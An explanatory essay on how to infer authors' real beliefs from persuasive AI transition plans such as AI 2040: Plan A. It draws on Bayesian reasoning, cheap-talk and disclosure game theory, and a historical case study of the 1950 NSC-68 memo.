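# Reading AI transition plans as persuasion: what a published plan shows about its authors' beliefs

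## What a transition plan is and why its intended reader matters

A transition plan is a published proposal for getting safely from today's AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task (authors differ on how much more it could do). Research groups, company executives and independent writers produce these plans, usually because they want somebody to act.

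The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The newsletter writer Zvi collected responses to the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and found that many readers struggled to separate what the authors expect from what they hope for. One of them, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, at first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. Hobbhahn then noticed another explanation, that the problem is hard and even the best available plan is a long shot. The authors themselves give something like their plan a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), an interview with one of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo.

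So an author can sincerely recommend a plan that is unlikely to work. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk, calls much the same kind of document a "theory of victory". It describes an endgame in which the risk of an AI catastrophe stays negligible, and a strategy for getting there. The group discusses three such endgames: countries could agree to halt AI development past some threshold; a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, could enforce safety on everyone else; or governments and developers could steer technology so that defence keeps outpacing attack. On this account, the strategy has to be plausible and prescribe action. A strategy can be plausible without being likely to succeed, so an author who gives a plan a one-in-ten chance can publish it in good faith. Readers can therefore infer only a limited amount about the author's expectations from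 the recommendation, and even less if the author also chose the arguments to suit a particular reader.

### The basic terms

Suppose Vera publishes a transition plan in which governments license every large data centre and cap the size of AI training runs until 2035. Her *intended reader* is the person or group that she wants to take action.

A *crux* is a belief that, if it changed, would change the author's recommendation. If Vera would drop the cap after learning that alignment (getting an AI to pursue intended goals) is easy, then the difficulty of alignment is a crux for her. In a community reference entry on the term, Bensinger, Arnold and gjm require only that changing one's mind about the crux would change another belief "a lot", so a belief can be more or less of a crux.

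A *report of belief* is a statement an author makes because she thinks it is true, and would have made differently if she had believed something else. For example, Vera tells a colleague at lunch that she expects superintelligence around 2031, and she would have said 2045 if that had been her estimate.

*Audience tailoring* means choosing what to say, omit or stress according to what will persuade a given reader. Vera sends the defence ministry a version of her plan that opens with espionage, and sends a trade union one that opens with jobs. *Omission* means leaving out a belief that bears on the recommendation. The ministry's version leaves out Vera's view that no government, including the ministry's own, could control a superintelligence. *Reframing* means giving a reason the reader accepts in place of, or ahead of, the author's own reason. Vera defends the cap to the ministry as protection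 against foreign theft of AI models, but she supports it because she fears the models will escape everyone's control.

### Why people list authors' cruxes, and how the list goes wrong

Transition plans contradict one another, and readers can't tell from the contradiction alone what to investigate. The underlying disagreement might be about timelines, the difficulty of alignment, the prospects for cooperation, or values, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

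The debate over *AI 2040* involves differing beliefs about cooperation, alignment and timelines. *AI 2040* prefers a negotiated slowdown to a complete shutdown of AI development because, in Zvi's summary, it expects a shutdown agreement to be unstable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours a shutdown, doubts the slowdown because he thinks humans and AIs working together on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether cooperation would last under the slowdown. The plan would let the United States and China destroy data centres if the deal collapsed, but Forethought objects that this threat keeps the peace only while both governments stay convinced that a sudden leap in AI would be too dangerous. A new president or fading public support could end that conviction. Other critics think superintelligence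 is a long way off and see nothing that needs slowing. Two authors with identical forecasts may also disagree because their values differ, for example if one gives more weight to the patients whom a delay would leave without new medicines.

Finding cruxes is hard even when everyone is trying to help. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with strong records. For eight weeks they searched for questions, usually ones with an answer by 2030, that would most change their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. In the institute's example of a fairly informative question, a worried participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would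 lower the estimate to 6.2%, but the more likely answer, no, would raise it only to 29.7%.

The worried group's median estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects, a common topic in public argument about AI, did not seem to be a major source of the disagreement for either side. The two groups differed more about the long run: how soon AI would far exceed humans, how often it would acquire dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. The sample was small, and the organisers had picked people who disagreed sharply. Still, these participants could summarise one another's arguments well and had agreed to look for the source of their disagreement, which someone writing to persuade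 a minister has not agreed to do.

Suppose an analyst has read only the ministry's version of Vera's plan and records "foreign theft of models" as Vera's crux. If that were right, Vera would drop the cap once the data centres were secure. But the ministry secures them, and Vera wants the cap as much as before. The analyst had recorded Vera's guess about the ministry's cruxes. The mistake also obscures why Vera disagrees with a rival author, who has published a plan without a cap and called the espionage threat exaggerated. The two appear to disagree about espionage, but their real disagreement is about alignment, so neither changes position when experts on spying are convened and reach a conclusion.

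Bensinger and colleagues point their readers to the essay *Is That Your True Rejection?*, about noticing which of one's own objections would, if answered, change one's mind. Vera could ask herself that question, but the analyst has to infer the answer from outside. The analyst can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss theft as a crux merely because it suited the ministry. A statement tailored to its reader can still be sincere. Vera may believe everything she said about the spies, and theft may be a second, smaller crux.

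### Four intended readers

Most transition plans are written for security officials, investors, employees or the public. The tendencies below follow from each group's position, but an individual official or investor may well not share them.

| Intended reader | What the reader can do for the author | What the reader tends to reward | What the reader tends to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | Restrict exports, guard laboratories, fund projects, negotiate with rival states | A named adversary; a measure that an existing agency could carry out; precedents from arms control | Anything that sounds like science fiction; doubt that their own government can handle the technology |
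| Investors | Supply capital and tolerate losses | Large markets, early dates, confidence that management has the risks in hand | Open-ended delay; statements to shareholders that later prove false |
| Employees | Join, work hard, stay; or refuse, resign and speak out | Moral purpose; signs that leaders take the dangers seriously | A gap between what leaders tell staff and what they tell outsiders |
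| The public | Vote, press legislators, accept or resist new rules | A story they can picture; fairness; benefits to their own families | Jargon; remote or bizarre futures; power for a few companies |

Stating a belief can help persuade one reader and put off another. An author who expects superintelligence within three years may interest an investor by saying so, but put off a voter worried about work. An author who thinks today's laboratories are reckless may win over some of their employees by saying so, but lose the executives whose cooperation the plan requires. So when a belief appears in one place and is missing in another, the reason may be that the intended readers are different.

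A plan's intended reader may not be the person it addresses. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one commenter couldn't tell whom the plan was for, saying that politicians neither know nor care about much of its subject matter. Another guessed that politicians' staff would read it, and that it would also raise the authors' standing and make officials more likely to take them on as advisers. If so, the long public website is written partly for a few dozen people in government. Most other people will see only a summary. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the prescription as "slow everything down", which leaves out the enormous economic growth the authors expect during the slowdown. Authors know that this will happen, and some choose their titles and opening lines accordingly.

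### Lying, omitting, stressing and translating

People who distrust a persuasive text often start by suspecting that its author is lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. A published text can contain lies in this sense, because its readers count as the people addressed. An honest error is not a lie, and neither is a scenario whose author depicts events without meaning anyone to expect them.

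Omitting something is not lying on the traditional definition, which requires a statement. Some writers on deception define lying more broadly, to include withholding information with intent to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson disagrees in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, arguing that every reasonable definition of lying requires an insincere assertion. For a reader trying to infer an author's beliefs, the label matters less than the practical difference between the two acts. A lie puts a false belief on the record, while an omission records no belief and has many possible causes, including lack of space and the author's opinion that the point is minor.

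*AI 2040* shows that a plan can leave material out of its main text to suit its audience without hiding it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took the long-run future in space out of the main text. They worried that Washington policymakers would recoil from a discussion of which kind of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. The team put this material in an epilogue and a supplement, where anyone can read it.

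*Stressing* means giving some true points more prominence than they have in the author's own thinking. The extreme case is what philosophers call a palter, a true statement meant to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before. Vera would be paltering if she cited three real cases of model theft to make the ministry think theft was her main worry. She would only be stressing if she cited them because the ministry knows how to deal with theft.

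*Translating* puts a point into terms the reader already accepts. Sometimes only the vocabulary changes. Alexander was warned against the term "UBI" (universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone), so he wrote "citizen's dividend". An analyst loses almost nothing, because the policy is still clear. Translating a *reason* is more delicate. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman has developed the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of "reasoning from conjecture", in which a speaker argues from within the listener's outlook without necessarily sharing it. Schwartzman considers the objection that this is insincere. The objection is much weaker if the speaker says openly whose premises they are, which plan authors do not always do. Framing AI as a race with China is a borderline case. Zvi dislikes the framing but defends its use in *AI 2040*, citing co-author Thomas Larsen's point that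 people in Washington think and talk that way, so a plan has to acknowledge it. But the authors also believe that the two countries are racing, so the frame is partly their own view.

Most disputes about what an author "really thinks" concern omission, emphasis or translation. Outright lies are hard to prove, because one must show that the author believed the opposite at the time, and they are risky for people who keep giving interviews. The milder practices are common, and authors sometimes admit to them. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader asked why the plan's shutdown scenario left out the enhancement of human intelligence. One author gave several reasons, including that the shorter scenarios had less detail in general, that he or she thought the topic less important than others do, and that he or she had been "a bit reticent" because it provokes people.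 An analyst who attributed the omission only to reticence, or only to a low opinion of the topic, would have missed part of the explanation.

### An order of work

To get from a persuasive text to its author's beliefs, it helps to take the questions in a fixed order.

1. Estimate what the statement can reveal at all, by asking how much likelier the author would be to write it while holding the belief than while not holding it. If anyone with the same goal would have written the same sentence, it reveals very little.
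2. Find the intended reader. The dedication and the place of publication are clues, but the action that the author asks for is usually a better one, because only certain people can take it.
3. Identify the kind of text. "Superintelligence arrives in 2040" is a claim about the future in a forecast, an event in a story in a scenario, and a target in a recommendation.
4. Compare the author's other statements, above all those to readers with different tastes. If Vera tells both the ministry and the trade union that theft worries her, the case for taking her at her word improves.
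5. Learn the author's norm of candour, that is, the rule the author follows about which beliefs to disclose and which to leave out. Silence from someone who promises to state every major doubt is far more informative than silence from someone who promises only to say nothing false.
6. Revise the list of cruxes. Vera's entry for theft might move down and one for alignment go in above it, with a note of how sure the analyst is of each. If the earlier steps turned up nothing, the list should stay as it was.

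## How much a persuasive statement or a silence reveals

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Vera thinks alignment is hard. Before opening her plan, the analyst already has a rough estimate, based on what people in Vera's position usually think. How far the plan should move that estimate depends on the *likelihood ratio*: how probable a statement or silence is if the author holds the belief, divided by how probable it is if the author does not. The rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

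odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75%. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Many sentences in persuasive plans have a ratio of about 1. Vera tells the ministry that the country must not fall behind its rivals. She needs a friendly minister to get her cap, so she would write this whether she thinks alignment is hard or thinks it is easy and wants the cap for some other reason. If the probability that she writes it is 95% either way, the ratio is 95/95, and the analyst learns nothing from the sentence about her view of alignment. The sentence may still be good evidence about something else, such as whom she is writing for.

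### What a silence is worth

The same rule applies to what an author leaves out. Suppose we start out 50% confident that Vera thinks alignment is hard, and her plan doesn't mention alignment.

A naive reader assumes that people write down what worries them, and so expects an author who thinks alignment is hard to stay silent about it 10% of the time, and one who thinks it is easy to stay silent 90% of the time. If this reader starts at even odds that an author thinks alignment is hard, silence shifts the odds to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

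Another reader notices that the plan tries to win over officials, who tend to dislike talk of machines that nobody can control. This reader thinks an author who finds alignment hard would stay silent 70% of the time, and keeps the 90% figure for an author who finds it easy. The ratio is 70/90, so the odds become 7 to 9 and the estimated probability that the author finds alignment hard falls only to about 44%.

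Both readers apply the rule correctly to the same text, but they reach very different estimates because they disagree about what a worried author does when writing to officials. Nobody can measure the 70% precisely, but an analyst can look at other plans for officials whose authors have voiced the worry elsewhere, and count how many left it out. A rough count is enough, because the estimate would fall only to 36% if the true figure were 50%, and rise to 49% if it were 85%, both far from 10%.

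The second reader should also react more strongly if Vera mentions alignment than if she stays silent. By that reader's figures, 30% of authors who think alignment is hard would mention the subject to officials, and at most 10% of other authors would call it hard, perhaps to look prudent. Suppose that all the worried authors who mention alignment call it hard. If Vera also calls it hard, the likelihood ratio is at least 3, and the reader's estimate that she believes this rises to at least 75%.

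### Talk that nobody can check

The 70% was a guess about how far Vera's aims pull her away from plain reporting. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave economists a standard model of that pull. A sender knows something, a receiver has to act on it, and the sender's messages cost nothing and commit nobody to anything. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. Sobel and Crawford found that a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's will, in effect, report only which broad category the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and repaired them; the theorem stands.)

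In *Module 4*, a lecture at Duke University, Jiang (2025) works through a simple case that fits Vera and the ministry well. Let m be the danger from AI development on a scale from 0 to 1. Vera knows m, but the ministry considers every value equally likely. Vera sends a message, and the ministry then chooses a level of caution, y. The ministry wants y to equal m, and its loss is (y − m)². Vera wants y to equal m + b, where b is her *bias*, and her loss is (y − m − b)². If b is 0.1, she always wants the ministry to be 0.1 more cautious than it would choose to be if it knew m.

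Vera can't credibly report exact numbers. If the ministry took her numbers at face value, she would report 0.6 when she saw a danger of 0.5, and get the policy she wants. The ministry can work this out, so it subtracts 0.1 from whatever she reports, and she starts reporting 0.7. Broad categories can still be credible, because Vera would have to exaggerate a lot to get from one category into the next, and she only wants to exaggerate a little.

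The width of the categories follows from one requirement. When the ministry hears a category, its best choice is the midpoint. An author whose m falls exactly on the boundary between two categories must like both midpoints equally, or else authors near the boundary would misreport. Her ideal policy is b above the boundary, so that point has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each category 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. That total must be 1 and w must be more than zero, so N categories are possible only if

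2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, two categories are allowed because they give 0.4, but three give 1.2, which is too high. The lower category has width 0.3, since 2 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 1. So the ministry can learn only whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). An author at 0.3 would like a caution level of 0.4. Saying "low" gets her 0.15 and saying "high" gets her 0.65, both of which miss by 0.25.

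| Bias b | Most categories possible | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none: the message conveys nothing |

Suppose Vera always wants more alarm than her reader does. When she writes that the danger is high, the ministry learns that her estimate is between 0.3 and 1. Stronger adjectives don't narrow this range, because if "catastrophic" moved the ministry further than "serious", an author whose estimate was 0.4 would write "catastrophic" too. She is as likely to express alarm at 0.4 as at 0.9 (a likelihood ratio of 1), so her alarm doesn't help the ministry tell the two apart. If she writes that the danger is low, the ministry learns that her estimate is below 0.3, which is a much narrower range. For an executive who wants 0.1 *less* alarm than the reader, the pattern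 reverses. Reassurance then means an estimate anywhere up to 0.7, and alarm means one between 0.7 and 1.

Even a coarse message with only two categories removes about 63% of the ministry's uncertainty, measured as variance, so a reader who ignores everything an advocate writes loses useful evidence. Jiang also shows that a sender who has not yet learned the facts would, like the receiver, prefer the arrangement with more categories. Vera's lack of credibility therefore hurts her too, which gives her a reason to build a reputation for accuracy.

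In a worse case, the sender wants the same yes-or-no decision whatever the facts, and Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, that such a sender can convey nothing about them. If Vera would demand the cap at any level of danger, her description of the danger doesn't show how great it is. Wolitzky also notes that cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, a stable situation in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to make them informative.

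Even an author with an extreme bias may be believable about which of two things is worse. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it is. The buyer learns nothing from praise for both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an author who wants as much alarm as possible, and doesn't care what it is about, can credibly report that misaligned AI worries her more than theft does. For someone listing cruxes, that ranking is more useful than the overall level of alarm. But Vera does care, because the ministry acts on theft more readily, so she would put theft first in the ministry's version whatever she thought. Wolitzky has a similar doubt about the theory,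 which is that if the sender even slightly prefers one option, that preference may decide the message.

### Facts that readers can check

A plan may also contain information that readers can verify, such as test results, budgets, contracts and sources of funding. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in separate papers in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In this setting, readers take silence as a sign that the withheld information is unfavorable.

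Suppose auditors have scored every AI company's safety from 1 to 5, each score is equally common, and each company decides whether to publish its own. If nobody published, readers would assume the average, 3. So companies with a 4 or a 5 publish. Readers then assume that a silent company has a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so companies with a 3 publish as well. The average for silent companies drops to 1.5, so companies with a 2 publish too, and readers take silence to mean a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied the idea to a salesman whose customers assume that any information he withholds is unfavourable to the product.

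In practice, companies withhold a lot of information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined the puzzle of why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price but wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager has the information.

Suppose that only half the companies have had an audit, that the other half would have scored just as well on average, and that a company can't prove it has never had one. A company with a score of 2 can now pass as unaudited. Companies with a 3 or better still publish, those with a 1 or 2 stay silent, and readers value a silent company at about 2.6. That is better than the 2 the company would get by publishing, so the unravelling stops there. Five out of seven silent companies have never had an audit. Silence is now only mild evidence of a poor score, where before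 it was proof. Its likelihood ratio is 2, because every company that scored, or would have scored, a 1 or 2 is silent, and so are half of the others.

So it helps to find out whether the author has the fact. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. If a manager mentions the audit in an interview and the company's plan leaves out the result, the analyst should read that silence much more harshly. Authors may also stay silent because publication itself would hurt them. A laboratory that doesn't say how it trains its models may be ashamed of its methods, or may only want to keep them from competitors.

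Nobody can audit Vera's private opinion of alignment, so unravelling doesn't apply to it directly. But we can still ask whether an author with the opposite belief would have been glad to say so. Officials may like hearing that a technology is under control. Suppose that half of all authors who think alignment is easy would therefore say so and half would stay silent, while the same 70% of those who think it is hard stay silent. The ratio is now 70/50, and Vera's silence raises the estimated probability that she thinks alignment is hard from 50% to about 58%. An omission can be evidence for either belief, depending on which one the reader would have welcomed more.

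### One text, two audiences

People outside ministries also read published plans. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied one sender addressing two receivers who act separately. They found that a second audience can make a statement more or less credible.

Suppose a company knows whether its next AI model is powerful or modest. It wants investors to think the model is powerful and regulators to think it is modest. The table shows what the company gains from each audience if that audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

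| The truth | Gain with investors | Gain with regulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is powerful | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| The model is modest | −1 | +3 | +2 |

In separate private meetings, the company would tell investors that the model is powerful and regulators that it is modest, whichever is true, so sensible investors and regulators ignore these claims. A public statement reaches both audiences, and the company then does better by telling the truth whichever kind of model it has, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline* and suggest it may help a firm that wants both a high credit rating and low wage demands, or a politician facing liberal and conservative voters.

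Conflicting audiences don't guarantee honesty, though. Suppose that telling investors the model is powerful helps the company just as much when the model is modest, so that the investor column is +3 and −3, and the regulator column is −1 and +1. The totals are then +2 and −2, and the company always claims to have a powerful model. The public statement is credible only if which temptation is stronger depends on whether the model is powerful or modest. In the first table it does, perhaps because investors soon find out about a modest model and punish the exaggeration.

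A second audience can also spoil communication that would have worked in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call *subversion*. People who write letters of recommendation may be less frank if the candidate will read them, and heads of state who negotiate in public may only posture. Vera might give the ministry her honest estimate in confidence, but shade it in a published plan that voters will also see. An analyst can't assume, though, that a private memo is always closer to its author's real view than the public text. It is closer if the public was the audience the author wanted to mislead, but the company in the first table reveals less in its private remarks to investors than in its announcements.

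Sometimes the author prefers to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay. As long as the boss says nothing, each may stay in the hope of being promoted. Similarly, Vera might leave open whether her cap could become a permanent ban, because supporters of a ban and supporters of a short delay will both sign a vague text. An analyst who concludes from the vagueness that she is undecided may be wrong.

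The theory has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran these games in a laboratory and found that senders conveyed more information when the theory allows honest communication than when it allows only babbling. Adding another audience also changed communication between the sender and the original receiver.

### Statements and acts that cost the author something

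A *statement against interest* makes the reader it addresses less receptive to its author. Suppose the ministry's version did include the point Vera left out, that no government could control a superintelligence. Perhaps only 15% of authors who believe this would risk telling officials, and perhaps 1% of those who don't believe it would write it, since they have almost no reason to. The ratio is 15, which raises a 50% estimate that the author believes the claim to 94%. Only the ratio affects the estimate, so the sentence is strong evidence even though few authors of either kind would write it.

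Jiang describes a similar result from a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken. In it, investors don't know whether a stock analyst shares their interests or wants to push the share price up. They can believe bad news but not good news, because an analyst who wants a higher price has no motive to invent a reason to sell.

A statement against interest is strong evidence of belief only if it actually hurts the author with the particular reader addressed. Vera's admission that the cap would slow economic growth probably hurts her less than it seems to, because officials distrust plans with no drawbacks and someone was going to ask her about growth anyway. If 60% of authors who believe the cap would slow growth would include the admission, and 40% of those who don't believe it would too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Similarly, a company that warns about the dangers of its own product may put off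 some customers while letting investors know that the product is powerful.

Costly acts work by the same logic. In the Columbia University lecture *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) explains that costs keep signals honest when they differ between kinds of sender, so that nobody gains by imitating somebody else. This difference matters more than the size of the cost. If Vera gives up a well-paid job at an AI laboratory because she thinks it reckless, her resignation is evidence of that belief, because someone who thought the laboratory safe would lose the same salary and see no benefit in leaving. The resignation reveals less if she had a better offer waiting. An expensive website costs a believer and an unbeliever the same, and mostly shows that whoever published it had money.

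Spending plans can reveal beliefs that their authors never meant to discuss. *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence?* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2021) sorts the signals in national AI strategies by whether the government sent them deliberately and whether other evidence supported them. These strategies are broader than transition plans but also have many audiences, from citizens to foreign governments. *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, a shorter Brookings account of the work, gives the example of a government that reveals it thinks its infrastructure is poor by planning to spend heavily on it.

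The same researchers found that some countries announced an interest in using AI for public services but lacked the conditions to support it. They inferred that other motives were more likely. This inference is weak because a government with poor public services may be especially keen to improve them. Missing conditions are therefore common among sincere governments as well as insincere ones, and the ratio may be close to 1.

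### Where real plans depart from the models

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the sender's bias exactly, but an analyst of a real plan has to guess it. The guess matters because an author with a bias of 0.05 can convey three levels of danger, while one with a bias of 0.25 can convey nothing about the danger.

The model also assumes that Vera's bias has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, since she wants 0.1 more caution at every level of danger. Real advocates usually want more caution because they think the danger is great, and people who think alignment is easy seldom spend a year writing a plan to cap AI training. Writing the plan at all is therefore evidence of what Vera believes, and the analyst should count it before reading the plan. If that raises the starting estimate from 50% to 80%, the same silence, with its ratio of 70/90, lowers it only to about 76%. The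 analyst shouldn't then count her general tone of alarm as further evidence, because anyone who wrote such a plan would have used that tone.

Most of these models also have a single sender, but teams write many transition plans. If Vera has a co-author who finds talk of uncontrollable AI embarrassing, the paragraph on alignment may be cut for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. The silence then has a ratio closer to 1 for each of them than if either had written alone. Separate statements would be more useful. Wolitzky describes a result by Battaglini in which two advisers, biased in different directions on a question with at least two dimensions, can together reveal the whole truth, because each reports only on the aspect they have nothing to gain by lying about. In a joint text, the reader can't separate the two reports.

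Finally, the models assume that everyone reasons correctly about everyone else's motives. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports an experiment in which senders' messages were more informative than the theory predicts, and receivers relied on them more than it predicts. Some people apparently tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave reputation out of their model, but authors who publish year after year have a reputation to protect. Many also follow a norm of candour, which changes how likely they are to stay silent about a doubt. So the table of categories is too pessimistic about many real authors.

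But trusting readers also make it safer to leave facts out. Unravelling depends on readers who notice that a fact is missing and ask why. An author writing for the general public can often count on nobody asking, and may leave out both good and bad facts to keep the text short. A test result missing from a popular essay is therefore weaker evidence of a bad result than one missing from a document for professional investors, who would have asked for it.

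## Finding the intended reader in plans for national security officials

How much we can infer from Vera's silence about alignment depends on whom she was writing for. Few plans name their intended reader, but five kinds of clues can help identify that reader.

- The action that the plan requests. An author who wants chip exports banned or a rival's data centre bombed is writing for people who can move a government.
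- Where the text appeared, and whom its authors briefed. A classified memo has a distribution list. A website doesn't, but its authors may have spent the launch week in particular offices.
- The analogies and quantities. An author writing for generals tends to mention the Manhattan Project and count divisions, and one writing for investors tends to count dollars and gigawatts.
- The objections that the author bothers to answer. If a plan spends pages on whether China would cheat and a line on jobs, its author expected questions about cheating.
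- What the authors have said about their purpose. This is the most direct evidence, but it may come decades later, and co-authors may disagree.

These clues show who the intended reader is, but they don't show what the author believes. An analyst who knows the intended reader can tell only which statements were easy for the author to make.

### NSC-68, a persuasive plan with open files

In January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's atomic bomb and possible hydrogen bomb. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the drafting. The resulting paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), reached Truman in April, and historians can now compare it with minutes, memos and later confessions. Nitze's team compared several courses of action and recommended a rapid build-up of military, political and economic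 strength. They wrote that "the fulfillment or destruction not only of this Republic but of civilization itself" was at stake.

The action the paper requests suggests that it was written for a small group of readers. Truman had to approve the policy, and the departments had to agree to pay for it. The main obstacle was the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, who had promised Truman to hold the military budget to $13 billion. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze classified the paper top secret largely to limit who saw the drafts and to keep them from Johnson. When the State and Defense departments met in March, Johnson refused to hear the conclusions and stormed out. Nitze recalled that Johnson eventually signed because the Joint Chiefs and the heads of all three services already had.

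Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that NSC-68 was meant to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could make a decision and officials would carry it out (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC 68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*). Nitze disagreed. In a 1993 lecture, printed in Nitze and Drew's *NSC-68* (1994), he said the drafters wanted to give the president a thorough assessment, and that informing the public could wait. Drew, the volume's editor, points to records from 1950 that fit Acheson's version better. In a meeting that March, Nitze said he was looking for "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". The team also brought in prominent citizens to restate the themes in what one of them, Robert Lovett, called "Hemingway sentences". Minutes taken in the room are stronger evidence than a lecture given 43 years later, so Nitze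 was most likely writing for senior officials first, with Congress and the public in mind.

The best-documented omission is the price. At a seminar in 1953, after leaving office, Nitze said the team had concluded that the whole security effort would need about $50 billion a year. If the paper had included that figure, he said, "we never would have gotten the concurrences". In the 1993 lecture he said instead that Acheson had ordered the omission, on the principle that a government should choose its policy before working out how to implement it. Nitze's own estimate had been about $40 billion for the military budget alone. Both accounts can be true, since following Acheson's principle may also have got the paper its signatures. But the 1953 account is earlier and less flattering to Nitze, so it probably describes the stronger motive.

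NSC-68 left out the cost of the policy it proposed. The drafters had a figure but omitted it because they thought it would alarm their readers. An analyst reading the paper in April 1950 could easily have mistaken the omission for uncertainty about the cost. Truman noticed it within days and sent the paper back with a request for cost estimates. In May he told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller, and he approved the policy only in September, after North Korea had invaded the South.

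### Did the drafters of NSC-68 believe it?

There are grounds for being suspicious of NSC 68. Acheson admitted to some exaggeration. *NSC 68 and the Problem of Origins* (Cardwell, 2011) quotes his remark that "we made our points clearer than truth". The drafters also knew that the government's own experts on the Soviet Union disagreed with them. Charles Bohlen and George Kennan thought Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, next about holding their satellite states, and only then about spreading communism. Nitze changed the wording to meet their objections, but by his own account never satisfied them. In *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Thompson)*, Thompson told Acheson that the conclusions did not seem to follow from the analysis. The draft called for sharp spending increases without discussing what the country was already spending,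 and he suspected that no very great increase was needed.

All this shows that the drafters overruled informed colleagues and wrote with more certainty than the evidence allowed. It doesn't show that they privately agreed with those colleagues, and their other words and actions suggest they didn't. In February 1950, in a study for State Department officials, Nitze argued that Soviet leaders were taking greater risks and that war through miscalculation had become more likely. The study was calmer than NSC-68, but it also warned of growing danger. In 1952 he complained to a superior that newer strategy papers underestimated the danger. In April 1953 he told John Foster Dulles, secretary of state in an administration committed to lower taxes, that the country needed higher taxes and more defence spending. Nitze was hoping to keep a government post and Dulles did not want to hear this, so Nitze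 probably would not have pressed the case if he had invented the threat in 1950 to win a bigger budget.

Even hostile historians tend to accept that the alarm in NSC-68 was sincere. Newman (1998), in *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument*, calls the document scare-mongering, but he also says that Acheson and Nitze looked at the world through "Chicken Little lenses", which implies that they believed in the threat they described. The drafters also made an honest error in repeating the CIA's estimate that the Soviet Union had 175 combat-capable divisions. Analysts later found that only a third were at full strength.

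Fordham (1997), in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, argues that NSC-68's main supporters wanted higher military spending before the two shocks that many historians use to explain the paper, the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China in the autumn of 1949. Nitze dated his concern to that spring, when European and American planners estimated that stopping a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion, and he feared that Congress would provide only $1 billion. Truman approved cuts to the military budget just a week after announcing the Soviet test, so the news had not converted opponents of higher spending either. The shocks may have strengthened Nitze's conviction, as Fordham allows, and they gave him an occasion to write. But an analyst who recorded the Soviet bomb as his main crux would have missed his concern about the weakness of Western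 armies in Europe.

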